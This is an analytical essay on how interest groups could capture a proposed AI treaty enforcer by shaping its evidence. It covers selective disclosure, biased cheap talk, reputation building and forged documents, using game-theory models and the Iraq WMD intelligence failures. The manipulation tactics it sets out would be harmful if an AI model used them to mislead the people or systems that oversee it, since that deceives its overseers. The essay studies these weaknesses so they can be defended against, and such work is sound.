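# Informational capture of an AI enforcer: how interest groups could steer it through the evidence it receives

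## What an AI enforcer is and why it depends on other people's evidence

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the authority and the means to detect and punish breaches of a fixed set of rules, such as a treaty that bans certain weapons or certain kinds of AI development. A few writers on advanced AI have proposed such systems, mostly for great powers that would each gain from an agreement to disarm or slow down but don't trust one another to keep it. No AI enforcer exists, so everything written about one is a proposal or a forecast.

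Informational capture is one way such a system could go wrong. An interest group (any state, firm or faction that gains or loses from what the enforcer does) steers the enforcer's decisions in its own favour by shaping the evidence it receives. The enforcer still applies its rules faithfully, but to misleading evidence, so the group can influence it without paying a bribe or changing its goals.

### Proposals for an AI enforcer

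In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution staffed by AI could hold to one goal for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Software can be copied without loss, error-correcting codes protect the copies against hardware faults, and storage at many sites protects them against local disasters. One of their examples of such a goal is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that parties with different values could create such an enforcer by agreeing on a compromise, jointly designing an AI that embodies it, and giving that AI the military means to uphold it. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they are more confident that a computer can store goals intact than that anyone can build a system whose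 goals are reliably fixed.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post of July 2026, begins by asking why states fight at all. There is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. But a state that disarms cannot be sure its neighbour will keep its promises, and states conceal and misrepresent the private information needed to find the settlement. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that the world lacks an authority that could catch and punish cheats, and to which each side could safely hand its secrets for checking. Creating an authority that states can safely trust with their secrets is arguably harder than creating one that can catch and punish cheats.

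Other versions differ mainly in scope. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, imagines a superhuman AI at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China, with a remit limited to keeping the peace. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and would block or audit any training run that might produce a rival to it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts a copy of such a system on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. Both proposals spend most of their caution on the enforcer's goals. Neyman wants enough transparency to assure the major powers that nobody has planted a backdoor, and Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the system will enforce only its narrow code. (A related idea,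 *Treaty-Following AI*, concerns AI agents that refuse instructions which would breach a treaty. Those agents police their own conduct and pass judgment on nobody else.)

The most detailed rulebook for a ban of this kind relies on people to enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty that would delay AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. The team does not expect states to adopt it soon, but the draft is useful here because it specifies which evidence an enforcer would need, whether a committee or a machine.

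### Three ways to capture an authority

An outsider can capture an authority by offering it incentives such as payment, changing its preferences, or controlling the information it receives. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) distinguishes the same three routes for human regulators.

Incorruptible goals would at most stop others from capturing an AI enforcer by paying it or changing its preferences. They may not do even that, because nobody yet knows how to build such goals reliably and some forms of payment could still work. Neyman, for instance, would let the night watchman earn resources in the world economy. A system that needs resources or access to enforce its rules might be lenient toward a state that offers them, while still acting on its goals.

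Even if engineers solve all of this, an interest group could still control what the enforcer knows, because a goal contains no facts about what a particular building was computing last week. *AGI and Lock-in* defines an aligned system as one that mostly picks actions that serve its goal, and whose failures are accidents and never attempts to defeat the goal. An enforcer that makes an error an interest group has prepared can still meet this definition, because the error is an accident on the enforcer's side. One commenter on Neyman's post raised the possibility of "an impartial judge that is hard to sway", but doubted that even a perfectly aligned AI would clearly improve on impartial human judges. Even a judge that resists pressure and flattery has to respond to evidence, which an interest group can supply.

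The standard economic model of capture deals with bribery. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes a firm, an agency that regulates it, and a Congress that sets the terms for both. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency finds out with a fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing. If the agency reports low costs, Congress pays the firm less, so a low-cost firm has reason to bribe the agency to say it found nothing. The agency can hide its finding but cannot forge one. Congress defends itself by paying the agency a premium for informative reports. If each dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars (because bribery is risky and clumsy), a premium s is enough when (1 + λ)s is at least as large as the firm's gain from silence. Congress also weakens the firm's rewards for cutting costs, accepting some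 inefficiency, so that the firm gains less from silence. In this model, the distortion occurs when the agency reports to Congress, after it has learned the truth, and no one can tamper with the signal it receives (later work on "soft capture" lets the firm supply that signal). An enforcer under informational capture isn't hiding anything, so paying it a premium for candour would not help. Lowering the stakes still would, because a group with less to gain has less reason to spend money on shaping the evidence.

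In Tai's model, an industry produces useful information partly for the chance to win an official over. A political principal therefore generally does better with an official who is somewhat open to that sort of capture, provided the official starts out more hostile to the industry than the principal is. If that carries over to machines, which is a guess, outsiders have one less reason to inform an enforcer whose preferences can't be changed. They would supply information only when the information itself moves the decision their way.

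### What the enforcer needs to know, and who knows it

An enforcer's evidence comes as data, threat reports and technical assessments. Data are records of what has happened, such as chip counts, power use, training logs and code. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty requires a report on any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), with the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations, and prohibits training above 10²⁴. Inspectors would get supervised access and could ask to see the model at checkpoints. Even so, the developer writes the code and makes the first estimate, the chip makers know what they shipped and to whom, and the operator of a facility knows what its machines are doing.

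A threat report is an allegation of a breach or danger that the enforcer cannot check directly when the report arrives. The draft relies on whistleblowers, whose identities it protects, and commits the United States and China to using their own intelligence services for verification. It calls for signatories to pass on relevant findings but only encourages them to contribute to verification. Intelligence services also choose where to look, and they have little reason to look for proof of a rival's innocence. Forethought likewise expects some warnings to come from outside, because the nightwatchmen cannot watch for a newly discovered way to cause a catastrophe until they hear of it.

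Technical assessments are tests, models or expert studies whose design affects what they can find. The draft restricts research into training methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities". No instrument measures that directly, so someone has to build a test or make a forecast. The draft's technical body may test new models itself, but the inventors of a new method will often understand it best.

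An enforcer would depend much less on what others chose to tell it if it could watch everyone itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that assigns a loyal AI to watch every person, and conclude that the cost would not be prohibitive, but the institution they describe has uncontested military and economic dominance. Among proposals that need the consent of rival powers, Neyman's calls for minimally intrusive surveillance, and *Treaty-Following AI* points out that states are reluctant to accept close monitoring because it risks exposing sensitive information. An enforcer that states agree to will therefore probably see less than one they cannot refuse. Greater intelligence would only partly make up for this. A very capable system will draw better inferences from a log than a human inspector would, but it still has to get the log, or some other trace of the same events. Proposals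 for verifying AI agreements would supply some of the missing evidence, but not all of it.

### An accusation, a prior and a threshold

Suppose a rival state accuses a computing facility that is open for lawful work of a banned training run. Before weighing the evidence attached to the accusation, the enforcer puts the probability of a breach at 30%. It shuts a facility down once that probability reaches 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

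The 30% is the prior, the probability that the receiver of evidence gives a claim before seeing it. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. Write B for a breach and E for the evidence:

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given no B) × P(no B)]

Suppose the rival, who is the sender here, attaches a satellite thermal image showing the halls giving off steady heat at full load. Say that a banned run would produce such an image 80% of the time and lawful work 20% of the time. The posterior is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so the enforcer acts.

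Working in odds is often easier. The prior odds of a breach are 30 to 70, and the evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there was a breach divided by its probability if there wasn't. For the image, that ratio is 4. Raising the enforcer's probability of a breach from 30% to 50% requires a ratio of only 7/3, or about 2.3, so somewhat weaker evidence from the rival would also be enough.

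An interest group can influence any of the numbers in this calculation. The facility's operator might commission a study that persuades the enforcer that lawful work produces steady heat 40% of the time. The ratio then falls to 2, the posterior falls to about 46%, and the facility stays open, though nobody has disputed the image. The group may also have influenced the prior, which rests largely on older evidence that other people supplied. If past reports had left the prior just under 20%, the same image with the original ratio of 4 would have left the posterior just under 50%.

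The action threshold, the 50% in the example, should follow from what mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of action against an innocent facility and M the cost of a missed breach, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the probability of a breach is p, action has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and inaction an expected cost of pM. Action is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

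p > W / (W + M).

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. Other costs give quite different thresholds, and different demands on an accuser who starts from a prior of 30%:

| Cost of wrongful action to cost of missed breach (W : M) | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio the accuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | none, the prior is already above it |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 9.3 |
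| 9 : 1 | 90% | 21 |

MIRI holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that has to make M enormous, which lowers the threshold so far that a weak accusation can be enough. But a more severe response should require a higher threshold. The draft treaty allows its technical body to pause a monitored run when findings alarm it, and allows targeted military action in the extreme case. These two responses shouldn't require the same probability. A mistaken pause does little harm, so the threshold for a pause should be low, but a rival who only wants to delay a competitor by a few months could exploit that.

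Both kinds of error benefit someone. If the enforcer closes an innocent facility, the competitor that accused it gains while the facility is idle. If the enforcer misses a breach, the operator gains, and so does the state behind it. Lowering the threshold of evidence for acting helps false accusers and raising it helps real violators, so no threshold protects the enforcer from both.

*Freeing Thucydides* partly answers this worry. It argues that agreements need enough verification, not perfect verification, that large-scale concealment is hard, and that states may accept some uncertainty and small expected losses if the alternative is war. This seems a reasonable argument that states might sign, but it depends heavily on the losses being small. Random errors fall on all parties and may roughly even out over the years, whereas errors that one party produces on purpose fall on its rivals and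 cluster in close cases, where a modest change in the evidence changes the verdict.

### Misleading with true statements

Even if an enforcer punished lies so effectively that no one dared to forge anything, a rival could still mislead it by withholding evidence. In the thermal image example, suppose the rival holds three images, taken on different nights. One shows the steady heat. The other two show the uneven pattern that lawful work produces 80% of the time and a banned run only 20% of the time. If the nights are independent of each other, the three images together have a likelihood ratio of 4 × ¼ × ¼, or ¼, and the probability of a breach drops from 30% to just under 10%. The rival hands over only the first image. If the enforcer assumes there are no others, it puts the probability of a breach at 63% and closes the facility.

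The image is genuine, and the rival has said nothing false about it. The enforcer calculated correctly from the evidence it had, and its only aim was to apply the rules. But an honest enforcer and true evidence don't guarantee a correct verdict, because the verdict also depends on which true evidence reaches the enforcer and what it assumes about the rest. An enforcer that allowed for the rival picking its best image would discount that image, but the size of the discount would depend on its estimate of how many images the rival holds, and the rival knows that number better than anyone.

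Finnveden and colleagues come close to this difficulty when they note that different summaries of a complex situation could lead to different judgments. They propose starting many fresh copies of the original AI, giving each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and having the copies compare their conclusions. That should reduce the influence of wording and order, but it would not give the copies any new evidence. In the case of the three images, they would all be working from the same photograph.

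## Threat reports: when claims that cannot be checked still change decisions

A rival with no satellite image can still tell the enforcer, without naming a source, that the facility is conducting a banned training run. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. Whether it should change the enforcer's decision depends on what the enforcer knows about the rival's motives.

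### What a biased sender can credibly say

If the rival gains from a closure whether or not there has been a breach, its accusation should change nothing. If the enforcer believed such accusations, the rival would make one in every case, so they would carry no information. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT notes on game theory, gives this as a standard example of a game in which no message can convey information. In the running example, the probability of a breach stays at 30% and the facility stays open.

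But many accusers' interests partly overlap with the enforcer's. A state might want its rivals restricted somewhat more than the rules require, but still want dangerous facilities restricted more than harmless ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender like this can convey. Their model suits a graded decision, so suppose the enforcer must choose how tightly to restrict a facility, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (closure).

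The facility's true danger, θ, lies on the same scale, and every value is equally likely. The enforcer wants the restriction a to equal θ, and its loss is (a − θ)². The rival knows θ and wants the restriction to exceed it by a fixed amount b, called its bias, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². The enforcer knows b. The rival sends a message, and the enforcer updates its beliefs about θ and picks the restriction that minimizes its own expected loss.

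Exact reports cannot remain credible in this game. If b is 0.05 and the enforcer takes reports at face value, a rival that sees a danger of 0.40 will report 0.45 and get exactly what it wants. An enforcer that expects this will subtract 0.05, so the rival will add another 0.05, and so on. Vaguer reports, in which the rival states only which of several bands contains the danger, can remain credible.

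For the bands to work, the rival must have no reason to name the wrong one. When the enforcer hears a band, it picks the midpoint. A rival that sees a danger exactly on the boundary between two bands must therefore be indifferent between their midpoints, which means that its own ideal restriction, θ + b, lies halfway between them. With θₙ₋₁, θₙ and θₙ₊₁ as successive boundaries, the condition is

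θₙ + b = ½ × [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2],

which rearranges to

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each band is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width d, then N bands have a total width of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N bands are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 0.05 allows three bands (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6) but not four (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 is 1.2). The lowest band is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, wide, and the others are 0.33 and 0.53 wide. The table gives the same calculation for other biases. Its last column compares the enforcer's expected squared error with what it would be if the rival said nothing.

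| Bias b | Most bands possible | Boundaries | Reduction in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

So a slightly biased rival is still quite a useful informant, but one with a bias of 0.25 is useless. The bands also get wider as the reported danger rises. When a rival that wants more restriction admits that a facility is nearly harmless, the enforcer can treat the report as almost exact, because the admission goes against the rival's interest. A report of "very dangerous" covers every danger level from 0.47 upwards, and the enforcer responds with a restriction of 0.73 however alarming the wording.

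These are the most informative outcomes possible, and Crawford and Sobel argued informally that they are the natural ones to expect. There is always another outcome in which the enforcer ignores every message and the rival therefore has no reason to put anything into them. (The theorem itself has held up. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

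All of this assumes that the enforcer knows the bias. Suppose it believes that b is 0.05 when b is really 0.30. The rival then never reports the lowest band, and it reports "very dangerous" for any danger above about 0.22, although the enforcer expects that message only above 0.47. A facility with a danger of 0.25 therefore gets a restriction of 0.73. An interest group could gain in this way by speaking through an apparently neutral research institute, without forging a document that could be exposed.

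Even a heavily biased accuser may be worth asking which of two suspects is the more likely offender. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller can truthfully say which is better because it earns the same from either sale, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a state that would be equally glad to see either of two rival facilities closed has no reason to lie about which is the more likely offender. It does have a reason to lie if it cares more about closing one of them, and Wolitzky doubts that results of this kind survive small changes in the sender's preferences.

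### Paying to be believed

An accusation that would not otherwise be credible can become credible if making it costs the accuser something. Potters and van Winden (1992), in *Lobbying and asymmetric information*, modelled an interest group with private information and a policymaker who knows the group may lie. They found that when the two have partly conflicting interests, lobbying can inform the policymaker only if messages cost the group something and the group wants action more in the cases where the policymaker would want it too.

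In the running example, suppose the rival gains H = $10 million from a closure if the charge is true and L = $4 million if it is false. A secret training run might threaten the rival as well as compete with it, so closing a guilty facility is worth more. Suppose also that the rival must pay the enforcer a fee c to file a report.

A fee of $5 million deters false charges, because a rival would gain only $4 million from one, while a rival with a true charge still comes out ahead after paying. Any fee between L and H has the same effect. Every report is then true, so the enforcer can act knowing only that somebody paid. Potters and van Winden similarly argue that a lobbied policymaker responds to what the message reveals about the group, and hardly at all to its content.

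With a fee of $1 million the separation fails. If the enforcer acted on every report, every false accuser would file, reports would carry no information, and the enforcer would do better to ignore them. If it ignored every report, nobody would pay to file one. The equilibrium lies between these, with both sides acting at random. False accusers file with a probability q that leaves the enforcer exactly at its 50% threshold:

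0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q) = 0.5, so q = 3/7.

Half of all reports are then false. The enforcer acts on a report with probability r, which leaves false accusers with nothing to gain or lose, on average, by filing. This requires rL = c, so r = c/L, which here is 25%.

These reports change decisions. A report arrives in 60% of cases, and the enforcer closes a facility in 15% of all cases. Half of those facilities are innocent, and the enforcer would have missed the other half without the reports. If closing an innocent facility is as bad as missing a guilty one, the enforcer does no better than if it had ignored every report. A higher action threshold would discourage false filing. At a threshold of 80%, false accusers would file with a probability of about 11%, and one report in five would be false.

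An enforcer with fixed rules might be able to deter false reports in a way that human officials cannot. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit in advance to a rule for responding can achieve more than one who always does what looks best at the time. Suppose the enforcer binds itself to act on just under 25% of reports, chosen at random. A false accuser would then pay a $1 million fee for an expected return of slightly less than $1 million, so it does not file. A true accuser's expected return is nearly $2.5 million, so it files. Every report is true, no innocent facility closes, and mistakes fall from 30% of cases to just over 22%. The drawback is that the enforcer has to ignore three out of four reports that it knows to be true. A human agency would find that very hard to sustain, and states might not tolerate an AI that did it.

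An enforcer that can check a claim before deciding depends less on the fee. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a lobbyist who wants the same policy whatever the truth and faces no penalty for lying, so only the risk of wasting his effort deters him from lying. Some false lobbying survives, because a politician who met only true claims would stop checking them. In the running example, if a wrong decision is ten times as bad for the enforcer as having to run a check, false accusers would file about 5% of the time instead of 43%. Raising the lobbying cost makes mistakes more common in this model, as long as the cost stays below what the lobbyist stands to gain, because the politician then checks less often. A check made only after the decision can still deter lies if a penalty follows, since the penalty works like a fee that only false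 accusers pay.

People seem to roughly follow the logic of these models, and experience helps. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000) reports signalling games played by both groups. The professional lobbyists behaved more as the theory predicts than the students did, separated true from false cases more clearly, and earned more money. This gives some support for a filing fee, though the players were individuals in a laboratory and no state's security was at stake.

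The fee need not benefit anyone. It can simply be destroyed, which theorists call "burning money". *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) proves a conjecture by Austen-Smith and Banks that as the most a sender can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes converge on those possible when talk is free. An enforcer that needs resources would have a stake in attracting accusations if it kept the fee, and destroying the fee avoids this.

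Differences in wealth distort this test, because a group's willingness to pay the fee depends on how much a closure is worth to it, and that varies enormously between groups. Suppose a large state gains $100 million from a true charge and $40 million from a false one, while a small neighbour gains $3 million and $1 million. To deter only false charges, the fee would have to be between $1 million and $3 million for the small state and between $40 million and $100 million for the large one. A single fee of $5 million would stop the small state from filing even a true charge, but would not deter the large state from filing a false one. Separate fees would work if the enforcer knew what each group stood to gain, but the large state would then have a reason to file through the small one.

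Some economists doubt that wealth matters this much. *Do More Powerful Interest Groups Have a Disproportionate Influence on Policy?* (Sharif and Swank, 2019) models two opposed parties who search for evidence, one of which can find it more easily. The stronger party produces evidence more often. But when it produces none, a rational decision-maker suspects that it has something to hide and leans towards the weaker party. On average, these effects cancel and the stronger party gains nothing.

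Their decision-maker knows how hard it is for each party to get evidence, and the parties can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. An enforcer that receives a bare accusation from a group with unknown backers has neither advantage. The cancelling also happens only on average, so a strong party that really found nothing is still worse off for staying silent.

In other models, groups whose interests match the public's get a hearing for free, while the rest pay to be believed. In a model by Cotton, as Sharif and Swank describe it, rich groups gain more access than poor ones but end up no better off, because the politician charges them for access. An enforcer designed to be incorruptible could hardly auction access like this, so it would need another way to keep access from favouring the rich.

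### Credibility built up and spent

A sender that will report again next year has its reputation to lose, which can do some of the work of a fee. Suppose an accuser is honest with probability λ. An honest accuser alleges a breach only when there is one, and a biased accuser always alleges one. After an accusation, the probability of a breach is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − λ)).

This reaches 50% when λ is 4/7, so an accuser that the enforcer considers at least 57% likely to be honest can get a facility closed by sending a letter.

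Biased accusers therefore want to look honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, credits Sobel with introducing the repeated version of this game in 1985, and Bénabou and Laroque with extending it to advisers with imperfect information. In both models, an adviser whose interests oppose the decision-maker's sometimes builds its reputation by telling the truth and sometimes uses it up by lying.

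Suppose the enforcer initially thinks an accuser is 40% likely to be honest. It then handles a series of small cases, all involving innocent facilities, and expects a biased accuser to admit their innocence half the time. One admission raises the probability of honesty to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%, which is already enough. Two admissions raise it to 73%, and four raise it to 91%.

But a patient biased accuser might admit every time that the accused is innocent. Its record would then match an honest accuser's exactly, so an enforcer that understood this strategy would still put the chance that the accuser is honest at 40%, however many clean reports it received. An enforcer that wrongly expected a biased accuser to lie half the time would put that chance at 91% after four clean reports. If each small truth costs the accuser $1 million in lost advantage and one big closure is worth $50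 million, it can afford to tell the truth for years. A good record in small cases is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a large one, especially when the accuser could foresee the large case.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of honesty, because a biased accuser is sometimes right. In Morris's model, an adviser loses reputation by saying what a biased adviser would want to say, even if it proves correct, and gains reputation by saying the opposite. An enforcer that followed this logic would give a state credit for clearing its rivals, but little or none for accurate accusations against them.

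If the enforcer keeps track of reputation, an honest intelligence service that has found a real breach may keep quiet, because the accusation would make it look biased and weaken its advice in later cases. Morris shows that if an honest adviser cares enough about its future influence, no information gets through. Keeping track of reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps to identify them, and Morris finds that either these benefits or the harm can be greater. An AI enforcer with a complete memory of every sender would presumably increase both the benefits and the harm.

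### The Iraqi weapons reports of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, having earlier said only that it could have them. The United States led an invasion the following March. According to the Arms Control Association, a commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's suspected chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

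Much of the biological case rested on one informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for producing biological agents. He turned out to be a fabricator. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the commission called the agencies' reliance on him, and their failure to scrutinise his claims, the "primary reason" they misjudged Iraq's biological programmes. He also influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. The commission's findings, which OnTheIssues excerpts, fault the military service that handled his reports for not even trying to validate them. Signs of trouble had emerged well before October 2002, but the analysts resisted them because his claims supported what they already assumed.

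In Bayesian terms, the analysts counted their prior belief twice. They trusted Curveball because his story fitted what they already believed, and then became more confident in that belief because of his story.

Testing whether the story was plausible did little to establish whether it was true. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* describes a cryptic reference in the commission's report, spotted by the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg, to American contractors who replicated the mobile design and found that "it works." A working replica shows an enforcer that such laboratories could exist. But a competent liar will also describe something that works, so the result is almost as likely if the report is invented as if it is true (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

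The claim gained credibility as it passed to more senior officials. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to produce them. He relied on CIA data, and according to the National Security Archive, the CIA relied mainly on information it had obtained indirectly from Curveball. Council members could judge the reputations of Powell and the CIA, but not Curveball's.

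The nuclear allegations included documents that appeared to show Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. An internal CIA memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), says a foreign government had supplied the documents. The United States gave them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in February 2003, after the agency asked for information. According to the memo, the United States expressed concern at the time about whether they were genuine.

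The IAEA could not inspect a sale that might never have happened, so it examined the alleged contract documents. It obtained correspondence from the government of Niger and compared the format, contents and signatures with those of the documents, VOA reported. It also discussed the charges with Iraq and Niger. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that one letter carried a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. They said another, dated October 2000, used the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s and the signature of a man who had last been foreign minister 14 years earlier.

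On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that "these specific allegations are unfounded" (Dawn, *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*). The CIA did not dispute this in its memo of 11 March.

Exposing a forgery removes the support it gave to a charge, but it doesn't prove the accused innocent. ElBaradei remained willing to look at fresh evidence on uranium imports. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, he based his wider conclusion that there was no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme on inspections, which had resumed in November 2002.

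The inspectorate tested the documents in about a month and reached the right conclusion, but it had no say over the war. On 17 March ElBaradei said in an IAEA statement that the American government had advised him the night before to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. An AI enforcer would have both the inspectorate's job and the power to act, so a correct finding could not simply be bypassed in this way, but an incorrect one would lead straight to punishment.

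The Niger papers were easy to test because they contained many details, such as who the foreign minister was, that an outsider could compare with public records. Curveball's story contained far fewer. An interest group that studied both cases would probably conclude that it should send testimony instead of forged official documents, or at least check the details in any documents it forged.

The IAEA's statute still asks members to share information that they judge helpful, and some states object to where this leads. Iran dismissed as fabrications the documents that other governments had given the agency about its alleged weapons studies. Russia argued in the 2010s against basing safeguards conclusions on intelligence from third parties. Their objections are partly self-interested, but a state can't easily rebut a document whose origin it doesn't know, and the accuser can choose which documents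 to hand over. (Sanctions listings at the UN raise the same difficulty when they rest on secret evidence.)

### Deception, error and pressure

The Iraq case involved several separate deceptions rather than one large one. Curveball invented the laboratories he described. Someone forged the Niger papers, but a government that passed them on may not have known they were fake. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, brought American officials a second informant, who reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA's own operations branch soon judged him a fabricator. His case is the closest of the three to informational capture, because an organised group with a clear stake in the outcome brought him forward, though that doesn't show the group knew he was lying.

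The analysts who believed Curveball made a mistake, and apparently so did some of their superiors. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said in a statement hosted by the Federation of American Scientists that he did not know before Powell's speech that some of the material came from a likely fabricator, and that he would never have allowed its use if he had. Other officials' testimony suggested that the agency had received warnings.

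Pressure is harder to establish. McLaughlin recalled spending much of the time before the speech removing unreliable material, including much that "the policy community" had added after the draft left the agency. That suggests officials wanted a stronger case, but it doesn't show that they changed the analysts' conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that the commission's report left this unsettled. The commission recommended pushing the agencies harder, while Carnegie asked whether too much White House pressure had caused the failure.

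These differences matter because fees and reputations mainly deter deliberate liars. An accuser who is sincerely wrong will pay any fee that a truthful one would, since both believe the charge. In his speech, Powell publicly staked his own reputation and his country's, which is about as much as a government can risk on a claim. The speech was good evidence that the American government believed its case, but that belief rested largely on Curveball.

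An enforcer that receives a threat report from a state would face the same difficulty. Officials who want a rival punished can pressure their analysts, reward the ones who find breaches and reassign the doubters. The analysts may then send the enforcer a report that they believe, from a service with an excellent record.

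## Selective data: misleading with true evidence

The rival that handed over only the most damaging of its three satellite images was practising selective disclosure. Economists study this with models of verifiable evidence, which a sender can withhold but cannot forge. The best-known result in these models favours the enforcer. Under the right conditions, a receiver that assumes any withheld evidence is unfavourable to the sender ends up seeing all the evidence.

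### How silence gives a sender away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) also credits a 1980 paper by Grossman and Hart. Suppose the operator of every computing facility holds a tamper-proof record of its power use. The records come in five equally common kinds, and an enforcer that read them would put the probability of a breach at 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%, depending on the kind. The average is 30%, which is the prior. Inspections become more burdensome as the probability rises, and above 50% the facility closes, so every operator wants the enforcer's estimate to be low.

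1. If no operator showed its record, the enforcer would put every facility at 30%. Operators whose records point to 0%, 10% or 20% would gain by showing them.
2. Once they do, silence comes only from operators with records at 40% or 80%. The enforcer therefore puts a silent facility at 60%.
3. An operator at 40% now gains by showing its record too.
4. Only the operators at 80% remain silent, and the enforcer knows what their silence means.

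Economists call this unravelling. The worst operators gain nothing by hiding their records, and the enforcer learns as much as it would from reading every operator's records.

However, this process starts only if some operator has a reason to disclose first. If the enforcer imposed no inspections and only closed facilities above 50%, every operator could stay silent at 30% and stay open, so none would have such a reason. The enforcer could avoid this by announcing that it will treat any silent operator as if it had the worst record.

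### When silence passes for innocence

Unravelling depends on the enforcer knowing that the operator has a record and which way the operator wants to push the decision. The enforcer must also be able to check what it receives, and disclosure must place little burden on the operator. If any of these conditions fails, some bad records can stay hidden.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that senders can withhold evidence when the receiver knows they may have none. Suppose half of all operators have no record because their meters failed at random. An operator with a record at 80% or 40% can now stay silent and pass for one of them. The enforcer puts this mixture of silent facilities at 39%, so they all stay open.

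If only 10% of meters fail, meter failure is a much weaker excuse for missing records. The enforcer estimates 62% for facilities that show no records and closes them, so operators at 40% prefer to show theirs. The worst facilities start to escape closure once about 23% of meters fail. An interest group could therefore gain from anything that makes missing records look normal, such as unreliable meters or a rule that lets operators delete their logs after a few months.

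The enforcer can also be wrong about the sender's interest. Suppose an outside institute holds the record, and the enforcer thinks it equally likely that the institute secretly works for the operator or for a rival. An institute working for the operator would hide records at 40% and 80%, while one working for the rival would hide the other three kinds. Silence is then equally likely whatever the record shows, so the enforcer's estimate stays at 30%.

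Partial verification causes a different problem. If operators black out parts of their records to protect trade secrets, the enforcer may be unable to tell the 20%, 40% and 80% kinds of facility apart. It would then put all three at about 47%, and the worst facility would stay open alongside the merely doubtful ones.

Disclosure may also harm the party that discloses, and for a state the main harm might be exposing military or commercial secrets. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, analyse a sender that must pay to have its evidence certified. Suppose a facility's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the operator's payoff is the enforcer's estimate of that safety minus any fee. If the fee is 0.1, their formula implies that operators below 0.2 stay silent. The enforcer then estimates silent operators' safety at their average,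 0.1, so an operator at exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 whether it pays or not. If the fee is 0.5 or more, no operator discloses.

In these examples the operator already has its evidence, but an operator can also choose what to find out. In Escudé's model the sender does this in secret. If it can prove at least some news that is better than the prior, the receiver ends up learning everything the sender learned. The sender still benefits because it avoids learning things that would hurt its case. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that watching the sender collect evidence, as an enforcer might watch an operator, never helps the receiver and can hurt it. A sender that is watched can credibly choose to collect nothing, whereas one that works in secret is tempted to look. They also find that when evidence is costly to collect, a small certification fee can help the receiver. Their sender would collect nothing if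 certification were free, but a small fee gives it a reason to find out whether the news is good enough to justify paying.

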